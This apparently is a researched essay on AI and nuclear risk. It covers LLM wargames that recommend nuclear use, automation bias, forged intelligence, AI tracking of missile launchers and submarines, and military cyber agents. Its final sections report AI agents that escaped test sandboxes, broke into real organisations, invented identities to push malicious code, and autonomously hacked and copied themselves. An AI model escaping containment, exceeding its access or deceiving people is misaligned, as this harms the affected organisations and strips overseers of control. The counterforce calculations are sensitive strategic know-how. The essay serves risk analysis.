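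Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran much longer games with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told.

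The models bluffed and used nuclear weapons with little apparent reluctance, though they rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to give way. No model ever made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines made a large difference. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models but only two of six with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a time limit. The samples are small, and win rates don't measure escalation. But Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games and became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant defeat, a change that a safety test without a deadline could have missed.

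AI Frontiers reports that the models in this study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure sounds like 95 per cent of decisions, but it fits 20 games out of 21. A game averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If *p* is the chance that any one decision is to use a nuclear weapon, and the decisions are independent, then

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>31</sup> = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.09

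If decisions were independent, about a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would be enough to produce nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This is only a rough guide to what the 95 per cent figure means, because one side's nuclear strike makes the other's more likely.

The history podcast Harvest of Mars objects that, in one scenario, Payne told the models that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. If so, a first strike in that scenario shows little except that the model accepted the premise. The objection is weaker for Payne's other scenarios, which included disputes over alliances and resources.

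Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models separate questions instead of running a game. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

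The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The added sentences, which said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three models.

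When given the same escalation prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. Five answers picked at random would all agree only once in 625 times, so the models do have tendencies, but a single answer is a poor guide to them. Answers can also depend on the language a model reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

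### From a game to a real decision

These experiments show that language models can recommend nuclear threats and that small changes in the question affect how often they do, but they do not show that consulting one would make an officer more likely to recommend war. In Payne's game, the model plays the leader, and nobody can overrule it. In the benchmark, it must choose one of five options, whereas a real adviser could ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues say their format is not meant to reproduce how people use language models.

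AI Frontiers takes this doubt much further and argues that political leaders will never defer to an AI on a nuclear decision, because they are confident in their own judgement and the public would be outraged. The article adds that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This is a good reason not to expect a president to ask a chatbot whether to launch. The argument is much weaker in the case of the Chinese ship, because the commanders apparently didn't know they were relying on AI, and distrust of chatbots doesn't make people doubt a report they think a human analyst wrote.

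Some American combatant commanders also want this kind of help. According to Futurism, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, has heard them ask for someone who could bring all the results of a war game into a crisis. An AI's summary of hundreds of simulated crises would reflect the habits of the simulated players. If those players never made concessions, as in Payne's games, the summary could make concessions look hopeless even though no player had tried them.

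Inconsistent advice is also dangerous because an aide who favours a nuclear threat could ask a model the same question several times and pass on only the answer that supports making one. That answer might persuade the aide's superiors, even though the model had little influence on the aide. Showing the superiors all the answers would mostly solve this, though they would have more to read.

In a better experiment, researchers would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis scenario, some with an AI adviser and some without, and compare their decisions. They could also plant an error in the AI's advice and record who noticed. Until someone runs such trials on a large scale, the wargames are moderate evidence about how models behave and weak evidence about how they would affect a real decision. The wargame evidence is strong enough to justify keeping an untested model away from a list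 of nuclear options.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

People with automation bias trust a machine's output too much and also overlook problems the machine does not flag. Keating regards the report on the Chinese ship as a textbook example.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how much people rely on AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much people relied on advice.

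The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for wrong answers, so the size of the effect may be different in a military headquarters. The shape of the curve is more useful, since it suggests that the riskiest period comes soon after an organisation introduces AI, when most of its staff know a little about it. Many armed forces are in that position now.

Automation bias can explain the analyst's mistake better than the commanders'. The analyst knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot and apparently did not check it. The commanders saw a report in the usual format and trusted it as they normally would. Schuler makes a similar point, that the format apparently made a flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had also labelled the report as using AI.

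False confidence can grow as information moves up the chain of command. An analyst may begin with an ambiguous manifest and a few intercepted messages. The chatbot turns them into a plausible sentence, which the formatting tool then presents as a finding. By the time a commander reads it, it may no longer show how thin the evidence was. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always officers who failed to mention uncertainty or question their data. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

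### Too many reports and too little time

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving leaders more information than they can digest. Some of it would be false, and even accurate information can mislead people who lack context. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that an adversary's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack, though the adversary might be moving them only to make them harder to hit.

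Overload can also let more errors through even when the error rate falls. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 intelligence reports a day, one of which contains a serious error, and the staff can check at most 100 reports thoroughly. In the ideal case, they catch the error. Now suppose AI makes reports so easy to write that 500 arrive each day, and the staff can still check only 100, chosen at random. If the error rate stays the same, they miss about four errors a day. Even if AI cuts the error rate to one in 500, they miss about four errors every five days, up from none.

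The numbers are illustrative, and a sensible staff would first check the reports that could lead to the use of force, rather than choosing at random. In the ship case, somebody did eventually check. So the danger is greatest when many urgent reports arrive at once, as they would in a crisis between nuclear powers.

AI is only one of several causes of time pressure. AI Frontiers says that manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons could leave leaders less than ten minutes to verify an attack and decide on a response. These weapons leave less time than ballistic missiles, even though they are not much faster, because they can steer around sensors and so defenders detect them later. AI-enabled navigation helps them avoid the sensors.

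AI used for planning and intelligence can shorten the time for decisions more indirectly. If one side can identify targets and prepare a strike within minutes, the other may feel it has to act just as quickly. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that leaders could authorise a response in advance because they no longer expect to have time to understand the situation. Nobody has documented such a case between nuclear powers, but the prediction is reasonable because commanders buy these tools largely to act faster than an enemy.

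The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how much extra time can help. President Kennedy's advisers talked for days, and their committee's recorded meetings run to 43 hours. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous options were proposed in the first frantic days and later rejected. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, so a tool that produces a polished plan within seconds could do the most harm at the start of a crisis. But the same tool could save hours of routine staff work, and a president could insist on using those hours to think.

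### What the list of options does

Accurate figures don't guarantee a sensible decision. Slovic and Lin describe "psychic numbing", in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. They illustrate it with survey experiments from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) involving nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner without further American military deaths. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in the other.

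Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent in the first version and 27.6 per cent in the second, although the second strike would kill 20 times as many people. When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

The experiment involved no AI, but it is relevant because staff could use AI to draw up a leader's options. An extra option can change the decision even if every figure in it is correct and nobody chooses it. A planning tool that adds a very large strike for completeness might therefore make a leader more likely to choose a smaller nuclear strike. Human planners can add such options too, and have long been accused of doing so, but software can generate many more options in the time available.

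The participants were ordinary Americans considering an enemy without nuclear weapons. A president facing Russia or China would also have to think about retaliation, which might matter more than how the options were presented. The result is a reason to test the menus of options that planning tools produce, but it is weak evidence of how often a leader would choose any of the strikes.

### Forged information

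An adversary, or a third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight, could also create false information on purpose. AI makes convincing fake images, recordings and documents cheap to produce. AI Frontiers reports that such forgeries have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images or spread them online. It also reports that participants in recent Chinese wargames have practised ways to "break intelligence", with each side using AI to distort what the other perceives.

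A forged manifest could have produced the same report about the Chinese ship even if the chatbot had worked perfectly. The forger would not have had to break into a military network, and might have needed only to place the document where the chatbot or the analyst would find it. A low error rate in ordinary tests is therefore only partly reassuring, as with the image classifiers that an attacker can fool. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies a related problem, that data from a crisis differ from peacetime data. Forgery would widen that difference at the time when an accurate answer mattered most.

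Forgeries can also make people doubt genuine evidence. A government that has seen many fake videos may dismiss a real one in which a rival's leader offers a ceasefire. Direct communication between governments is a good defence against both problems, because a leader can ask the other side whether a recording is real. The other side may lie, but its answer is harder for an outsider to forge.

### Would people have done better?

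Intelligence produced by people was unreliable long before chatbots. No AI was involved in the *Yinhe* affair or the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers and then in missiles. False claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction preceded the 2003 war. Leaders also make their own errors. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence and three other biases, and points out that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on theirs.

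AI could catch some of these mistakes. Software could compare a ship's stated cargo with its earlier voyages and flag a report that rests on a single source. It could have checked the Belgrade address against other maps. The upgrade to Maven after Minab is meant to do something similar. An AI could also argue against the prevailing view in a meeting where junior officers hesitate to contradict a general. But a language model can produce a persuasive objection to a correct conclusion as easily as to a false one.

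Nobody has published how often AI-assisted reports contain serious errors compared with reports by unaided analysts. The ship case doesn't show which is more error-prone, because it is one failure among an unknown number of reports. The terrible mistakes people have made don't show that AI is safer, either. As with false alarms in missile warning, a tool could reduce the error rate and still add to the risk.

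An assessor should therefore rate a tool that finds contradictions and points analysts to the original evidence as a lower risk than one that writes finished reports, even if both use the same language model. Where a report could lead to the use of force against a nuclear-armed state, the armed forces could require a label on any AI-assisted text and have a second analyst work from the original documents without the first analyst's chatbot. In the ship case, that second analyst would have had to read the manifest before the aircraft took off.

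## AI that helps find and strike nuclear forces

Accurate AI could also make nuclear war more likely if it located a country's nuclear missiles and submarines well enough for an attacker to destroy them before they fired. A first strike would then look more attractive in a crisis. The threatened government would have reason to launch early, scatter its weapons or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital, and each of those reactions makes a mistaken launch more likely.

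The debate predates the current interest in AI. In 2017, Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.) States had protected their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them. Lieber and Press thought that accurate missiles had made hardening less effective and that better remote sensing had done the same to hiding. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal, which would give its rivals more to fear.

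*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops in which the research institute RAND asked about AI specifically. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, disagreed because its members thought most machine-learning systems are inherently easy to fool, so states could hide their launchers through deception. Later research mostly supports the second group on submarines, but the question is more open for land-based missiles.

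### What a disarming strike requires

Suppose an attacker wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher mounted on a large truck. The attacker first has to collect data on it, and radar satellites are useful for this because they work at night and through cloud. Software then has to combine the data, for instance by matching a shape in a radar image with an intercepted radio signal and the known position of a missile base. AI could help most at this stage, because satellites produce far more images than analysts can examine.

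Next, the attacker has to track the launcher until a weapon arrives. A launcher truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's thirty-minute flight. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low, fast path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, the truck could move only about 7 kilometres. Finally, the attacker has to hit every launcher at almost the same time, because the crews of any that survive will probably fire.

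Small chances of failure at each stage add up. If the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of finding a launcher, a 97 per cent chance of tracking it and a 96 per cent chance of destroying it, the overall chance of success is about 90 per cent.

### Twenty launchers

Now suppose the enemy has 20 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability *p*. Then

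chance that none survives = *p*<sup>20</sup>

At *p* = 0.9, the chance of destroying all 20 launchers is about 12 per cent, and on average two survive. At *p* = 0.99, the chance is about 82 per cent. A modest improvement against each launcher therefore greatly increases the chance of destroying the whole force. But to be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 20, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each.

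Real failures are not independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and communications links against every launcher. If the defender finds netting that hides one truck from the software, it can cover all its trucks the same way. In the extreme case, the system finds either every launcher or none, and it works nine times out of ten. Each launcher's chance of destruction is still 0.9, but the chance that none survives rises from 12 to 90 per cent. The chance that ten or more survive also rises, from about seven in a million to 10 per cent. Peacetime tests would not show whether failures are closer to independent or to all-or-nothing, because a sensible defender saves its best countermeasures for a war.

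Many sceptics think no leader would gamble on a disarming strike. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead might make such a strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a similar view among optimists, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

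This is convincing in peacetime, when the alternative to striking is peace. In a severe crisis, a leader might believe that the enemy is about to fire anyway. Let *q* be the probability that the enemy will fire all 20 missiles if the leader waits. The expected number of incoming missiles is then 20*q* if the leader waits and 20(1 − *p*) if the leader strikes first. A leader minimising that number would strike once *q* exceeds 1 − *p*. A leader who considers even one missile unacceptable would strike only once *q* exceeds 1 − *p*<sup>20</sup>, a much higher threshold.

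| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Strike if enemy launch seems likelier than this, to minimise missiles | Strike if enemy launch seems likelier than this, to avoid any missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 per cent | 10 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 0.99 | 82 per cent | 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 0.999 | 98 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent |

The calculation leaves out three reasons to wait: the people the first strike would kill, the chance of a negotiated way out, and any moral objection to starting a nuclear war. But it shows why the sceptics' argument weakens as tracking improves. At 0.9, only a leader willing to accept a couple of nuclear explosions at home has much reason to strike first, while at 0.99 a very cautious leader who misjudges the enemy's intentions might also strike.

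A successful strike might not count as a global catastrophe. Pimpale expects missiles to become so accurate that an attacker could use very small warheads, which would cause little fallout and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would remove one of the main reasons for restraint. A global catastrophe would occur if the strike failed and the defender's surviving missiles hit cities, or if the defender launched everything because it feared such a strike.

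### Missile defence

Missile defence makes an imperfect first strike more useful because it may stop the few missiles that survive. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 single-missile launchers, and an 80 per cent chance of shooting down each missile fired by the survivors. The chance that no missile reaches its target is about 67 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without missile defence. If all 20 launchers fired, the same defence would let about four missiles through. A government can therefore sincerely describe its defence as too weak to threaten anyone, while its rival sees it as a way to stop retaliation after a first strike.

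AI could improve missile defence by helping to tell warheads from decoys and by assigning interceptors faster. Pimpale focuses more on cost. He writes that a missile might now cost $1 million and the interceptor that stops it $10 million, so an attacker can always overwhelm a defence by building more missiles. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, as the United States hopes to do with its Golden Dome system.

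Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only bring it down to the price of the missile. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to make production much cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he assumes the rival's costs stay the same, and a country slightly behind in AI would save money too.

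*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligent AI could easily overcome a defender's countermeasures. A state can add decoys to its missiles or attack the satellites that guide the interceptors. A missile defence that stops every missile therefore seems unlikely, but one that could stop a handful of surviving missiles is much more plausible.

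### Silos and mobile launchers

AI makes little difference to finding silos, because rivals already know where they are. A silo's main protection against an accurate missile is that its crew can fire before the missile arrives. Better targeting therefore adds to the pressure to launch on warning.

Mobile launchers depend on hiding, so AI threatens them more directly. The main technical objection, made by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson and summarised in War on the Rocks, is that few images of mobile nuclear launchers exist to train on, while commercial trucks that look like them are common. Some AI researchers at RAND's workshops expected real training data to matter less as simulations improved. Simulated images could show a launcher in every kind of weather, but not under camouflage the developers had never seen.

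Mistaking trucks for launchers may also matter less to an attacker than it seems. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 200,000 similar trucks, and the software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but also flags one truck in a thousand. Its list would contain about 220 vehicles, 200 of them ordinary trucks. An attacker with a small arsenal could not use such a list, but the United States or Russia has enough warheads to strike every vehicle on it. Doing so would kill many truck drivers and people near them, and a strike that large would no longer look clean or limited.

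A defender could use decoys to add false targets to the attacker's list and tunnels to hide its real launchers. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new technologies to help both sides. Together, these technologies could let an attacker constantly track launchers, submarines and bombers, but they could also improve the defender's deception, warning and communications. On land, the outcome probably depends on how large the defender's country is, how many launchers it has, and whether it can keep moving them.

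### Submarines

Water hides submarines from most sensors because radio and light do not travel far through it. Navies therefore mainly listen for sound, and the newest submarines make very little. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulses from well beyond the range at which the sonar can detect it, and leave.

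*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software cannot fully solve the problem of finding submarines. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. As in missile warning, there is a trade-off between false alarms and missed targets, but with so many decisions, even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than anyone can follow up. Neural networks can improve this trade-off, especially when their designers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics, but published systems still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

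Stefanick also works out how long a search would take. Five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each area. The hunters know the boundaries, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance. His results fit the standard formula for a random search,

chance of finding one submarine = 1 − *e*<sup>−*nwvt*/*A*</sup>

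where *n* is the number of hunters, *w* the width of the strip each one sweeps (20 kilometres), *v* its speed (10 kilometres an hour), *t* the time and *A* the area. After 180 days, the chance of having found any given submarine is about 95 per cent, and the chance of having found all five is 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent.

The same formula roughly estimates the chance of finding all five submarines in a one-week crisis at 1 in 75,000. If AI somehow increased the detection range tenfold, the chance would rise to about 14 per cent. Even then, the hunters would have to keep following each submarine they found while looking for the others. American missile submarines would be even harder to find because they can hide in an area roughly ten times as large.

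The more realistic method is to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port. This would take a large share of the American attack submarine fleet, which shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Long-range underwater drones could do some of the work, and Pimpale considers them the only way to keep track of submarines that satellites have spotted. Stefanick is doubtful, because the drones would have to pass repeatedly through waters that the enemy patrols and fills with decoys, which can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine.

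Satellites are the main alternative. Pimpale mentions radar that detects a submarine's wake at the surface and lasers that might detect the submarine itself at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. But submarines that move slowly and stay deep disturb the surface much less, and Stefanick finds no available evidence that such sensors can reliably track them across the open ocean.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, but limits this finding to fleets that are survivable today. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming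 water is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied, which may be making submarines harder to find.

According to an article in Asia Times, AI-linked sensor networks could make the oceans largely transparent by the 2030s. This is most plausible in narrow straits and coastal waters, where a navy can install sensors and collect data for years. Those are usually the waters around its own bases, so the same AI would often protect its missile submarines from foreign forces hunting them.

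### Why belief can be enough

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking nuclear forces can destabilise a crisis if people merely think it works, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes their warning that even modest gains in combining data on missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". A government that underestimates the threat could lose its deterrent, so it has reason to plan for the worst before it has proof that its weapons are vulnerable.

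A Chinese claim from 2025 shows how hard it is to judge such a capability from outside. Researchers at a Chinese helicopter institute reported an AI system that would leave submarines only a 5 per cent chance of escape, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that this was psychological warfare. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* explains that the figure came from a simulation with dense layers of connected sensors, which China could realistically install only in straits or waters it already controls. The claim is therefore worrying for American attack submarines near China, but it is little evidence of a threat to missile submarines in the open Pacific.

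Russia has already reacted to a threat that may never fully materialise. In 2015 its state television showed plans for a nuclear-powered torpedo, now named Poseidon, that would cross an ocean largely on its own and destroy a coastal city. Geist and Lohn see it as a response to Russian fears that American targeting and missile defence could defeat a normal retaliatory strike. Pimpale says a worried state might also build more missiles, keep them on higher alert, or sabotage its rival's AI projects. He warns that physical attacks on data centres would probably start a war.

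A state that fears losing its second strike could also become less careful with its own AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that governments confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating parts of a launch to save time. He adds that it is too early to test this with evidence. If he is right, the worst damage from an American tracking system might come from the software another country installs in response.

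### Drones near nuclear forces

Surveillance drones can cause the same fear even without a breakthrough in detection. Maas and colleagues point out that autonomous drones can stay near nuclear forces for much longer than crewed vehicles. The state using the drones may only want to monitor those forces, but the other side may think the drones are scouting targets for a first strike or waiting to attack.

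The problem is worst at sea, where drones searching for ordinary attack submarines may end up among missile submarines. China keeps both in some of the same waters. Stefanick quotes a recommendation that American leaders therefore consider limiting anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines, even if this somewhat reduces their conventional advantage. Shooting down a drone is also an easier decision for the defender than sinking a crewed vessel, because nobody dies, but the owner might interpret the loss of several drones at once as preparation for a launch.

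Someone judging a surveillance drone should ask where it patrols, how long it stays, whether it could carry a weapon, and whether the other side could tell. The same model of drone could be reassuring if it photographs missile bases on an agreed schedule, but not if it follows a missile submarine day and night.

### Whose weapons are the target?

The risk depends heavily on which country's forces the AI helps to find.

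| Force | Main protection | How exposed it is to better AI |
|---|---|---|
| American missile submarines | Quiet boats in a vast area of open ocean | Very little for the next two decades |
| British missile submarines | Quiet boats, but usually only one on patrol | Little, though a single detection could matter a great deal |
| Russian and Chinese missile submarines | Defended waters close to home | Moderately, mainly if American submarines follow them from port |
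| A large force of mobile launchers | Numbers, movement and decoys | Moderately |
| A small force of mobile launchers | Tunnels, camouflage and surprise | Heavily |
| Missiles in silos | Concrete and the option of firing early | Already exposed, with or without AI |

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press's original article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were in danger. That objection doesn't apply to North Korea, which relies largely on land-based launchers and is small enough for satellites to revisit often. It is fairly close to the example of 20 launchers, and it has more reason than the United States to fire early or delegate authority to do so.

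China is between these extremes. Its missile submarines are noisier than American and British ones, and they have to pass through narrow straits to reach the open Pacific. But China has mobile launchers and new silos, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of these forces at once. RUSI interprets China's growing arsenal and its network of underwater sensors as parts of one effort to protect its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

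An assessor could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same sonar software. It could add to the risk of nuclear war when used on an American attack submarine assigned to follow Chinese missile submarines, even if it never makes a mistake. It could reduce the risk when China uses it on sensors that guard those submarines, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear losing them.

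## Cyber agents and automated forces

The danger with cyber agents and automated forces is that their owners lose control of them, whereas software that tracks submarines can make war more likely even when it works as its owner intends. An AI agent built for cyberattack might keep spreading after its makers tried to stop it. An automated army might carry out orders from whoever reached the top of its chain of command, including a hacker, a general planning a coup or a faulty AI.

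### The argument about cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* is about AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without any human involvement. A drone that its owner can no longer control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar think a rogue drone is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Software needs neither fuel nor ammunition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

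1. States will want agents that can attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives them leverage over an enemy. Competition will push them to deploy the agents before testing them properly.
2. An agent will be able to run a whole operation by itself, from studying the target to doing the damage.
3. It could copy itself to computers around the world, either because its makers designed it to or because copying helps it to complete its task.
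4. Defenders would have to find every copy, since the ones they missed could rebuild the network. Meanwhile the agent could go on attacking the services that keep people alive.

Their definition of a catastrophe is looser than most. They take it from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of his scale. The tsunami killed about 230,000 people, so a cyber agent could meet their definition and still cause far fewer than a million deaths.

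States clearly have a motive to build such agents, though Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence in 2025 that any had deployed one. The best-documented case since then is an espionage campaign. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against government bodies and critical infrastructure, with people still choosing the targets (summarised in Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*).

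Dubber and Lazar also suggest that a small state might want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders or cut off its networks. This is less convincing, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. A state can hardly prove that its cyber weapon works without revealing the flaws it exploits, which the enemy would then fix. Dubber and Lazar make much the same point when they explain why a treaty banning these weapons would be hard to verify.

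### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2025 AI could already help with most stages of a cyberattack, but Dubber and Lazar thought no system could yet reliably plan and coordinate all of them. Accidents at AI laboratories in 2026 showed that this gap had mostly closed.

The most serious accident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They did all this without being told to, exploiting previously unknown flaws, running their own code on dozens of servers, and using messages on an improvised noticeboard to share discoveries and divide up the work.

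Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models broke into real organisations, three in total. The models had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. They used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

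*Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute ended every run within about an hour of its first security alert. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, which helps to explain why its rate was so much higher than Anthropic's.

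Other cases became public in September. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a Google model got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing login details for websites it took to be part of a test. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that opened restricted files on an Australian health statistics portal in June. OpenAI says the agent saw no patient records. The company took nearly three months to tell the Australian government, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

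The laboratories probably did not stage the whole series of disclosures to advertise how powerful their models were, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether they had. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and neither the British institute nor the Australian prime minister was selling a model.

The accidents are strong evidence that AI agents can break into ordinary networks without human help. They are weaker evidence about power stations, because most of the victims had poor defences and none of the agents tried to control industrial machinery. They are also poor evidence of how often a military agent would misbehave. One of Anthropic's newer models stopped by itself once it had evidence that its target was real, but the makers of a cyber weapon would have to remove that kind of restraint.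 Newer models are also not always more restrained. In September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

The same skills help defenders. After the July incident, OpenAI argued that such models could find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This is plausible for a modern software company, but a water utility with thirty-year-old control equipment may know about a flaw for years before it can shut down for repairs.

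### Copying and removal

An agent that breaks into computers is easy to stop if it runs in one place. OpenAI's models ran on the company's own machines, so OpenAI could end the attack by ending the tests. The evidence that an agent could survive by copying itself comes from a laboratory experiment.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told models to break into a computer and install a working AI model on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Neither could copy itself, because Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so they installed a freely available model instead. A smaller free model installed a copy of itself in 33 per cent of runs. In one trial it spread through a chain of four computers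 on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

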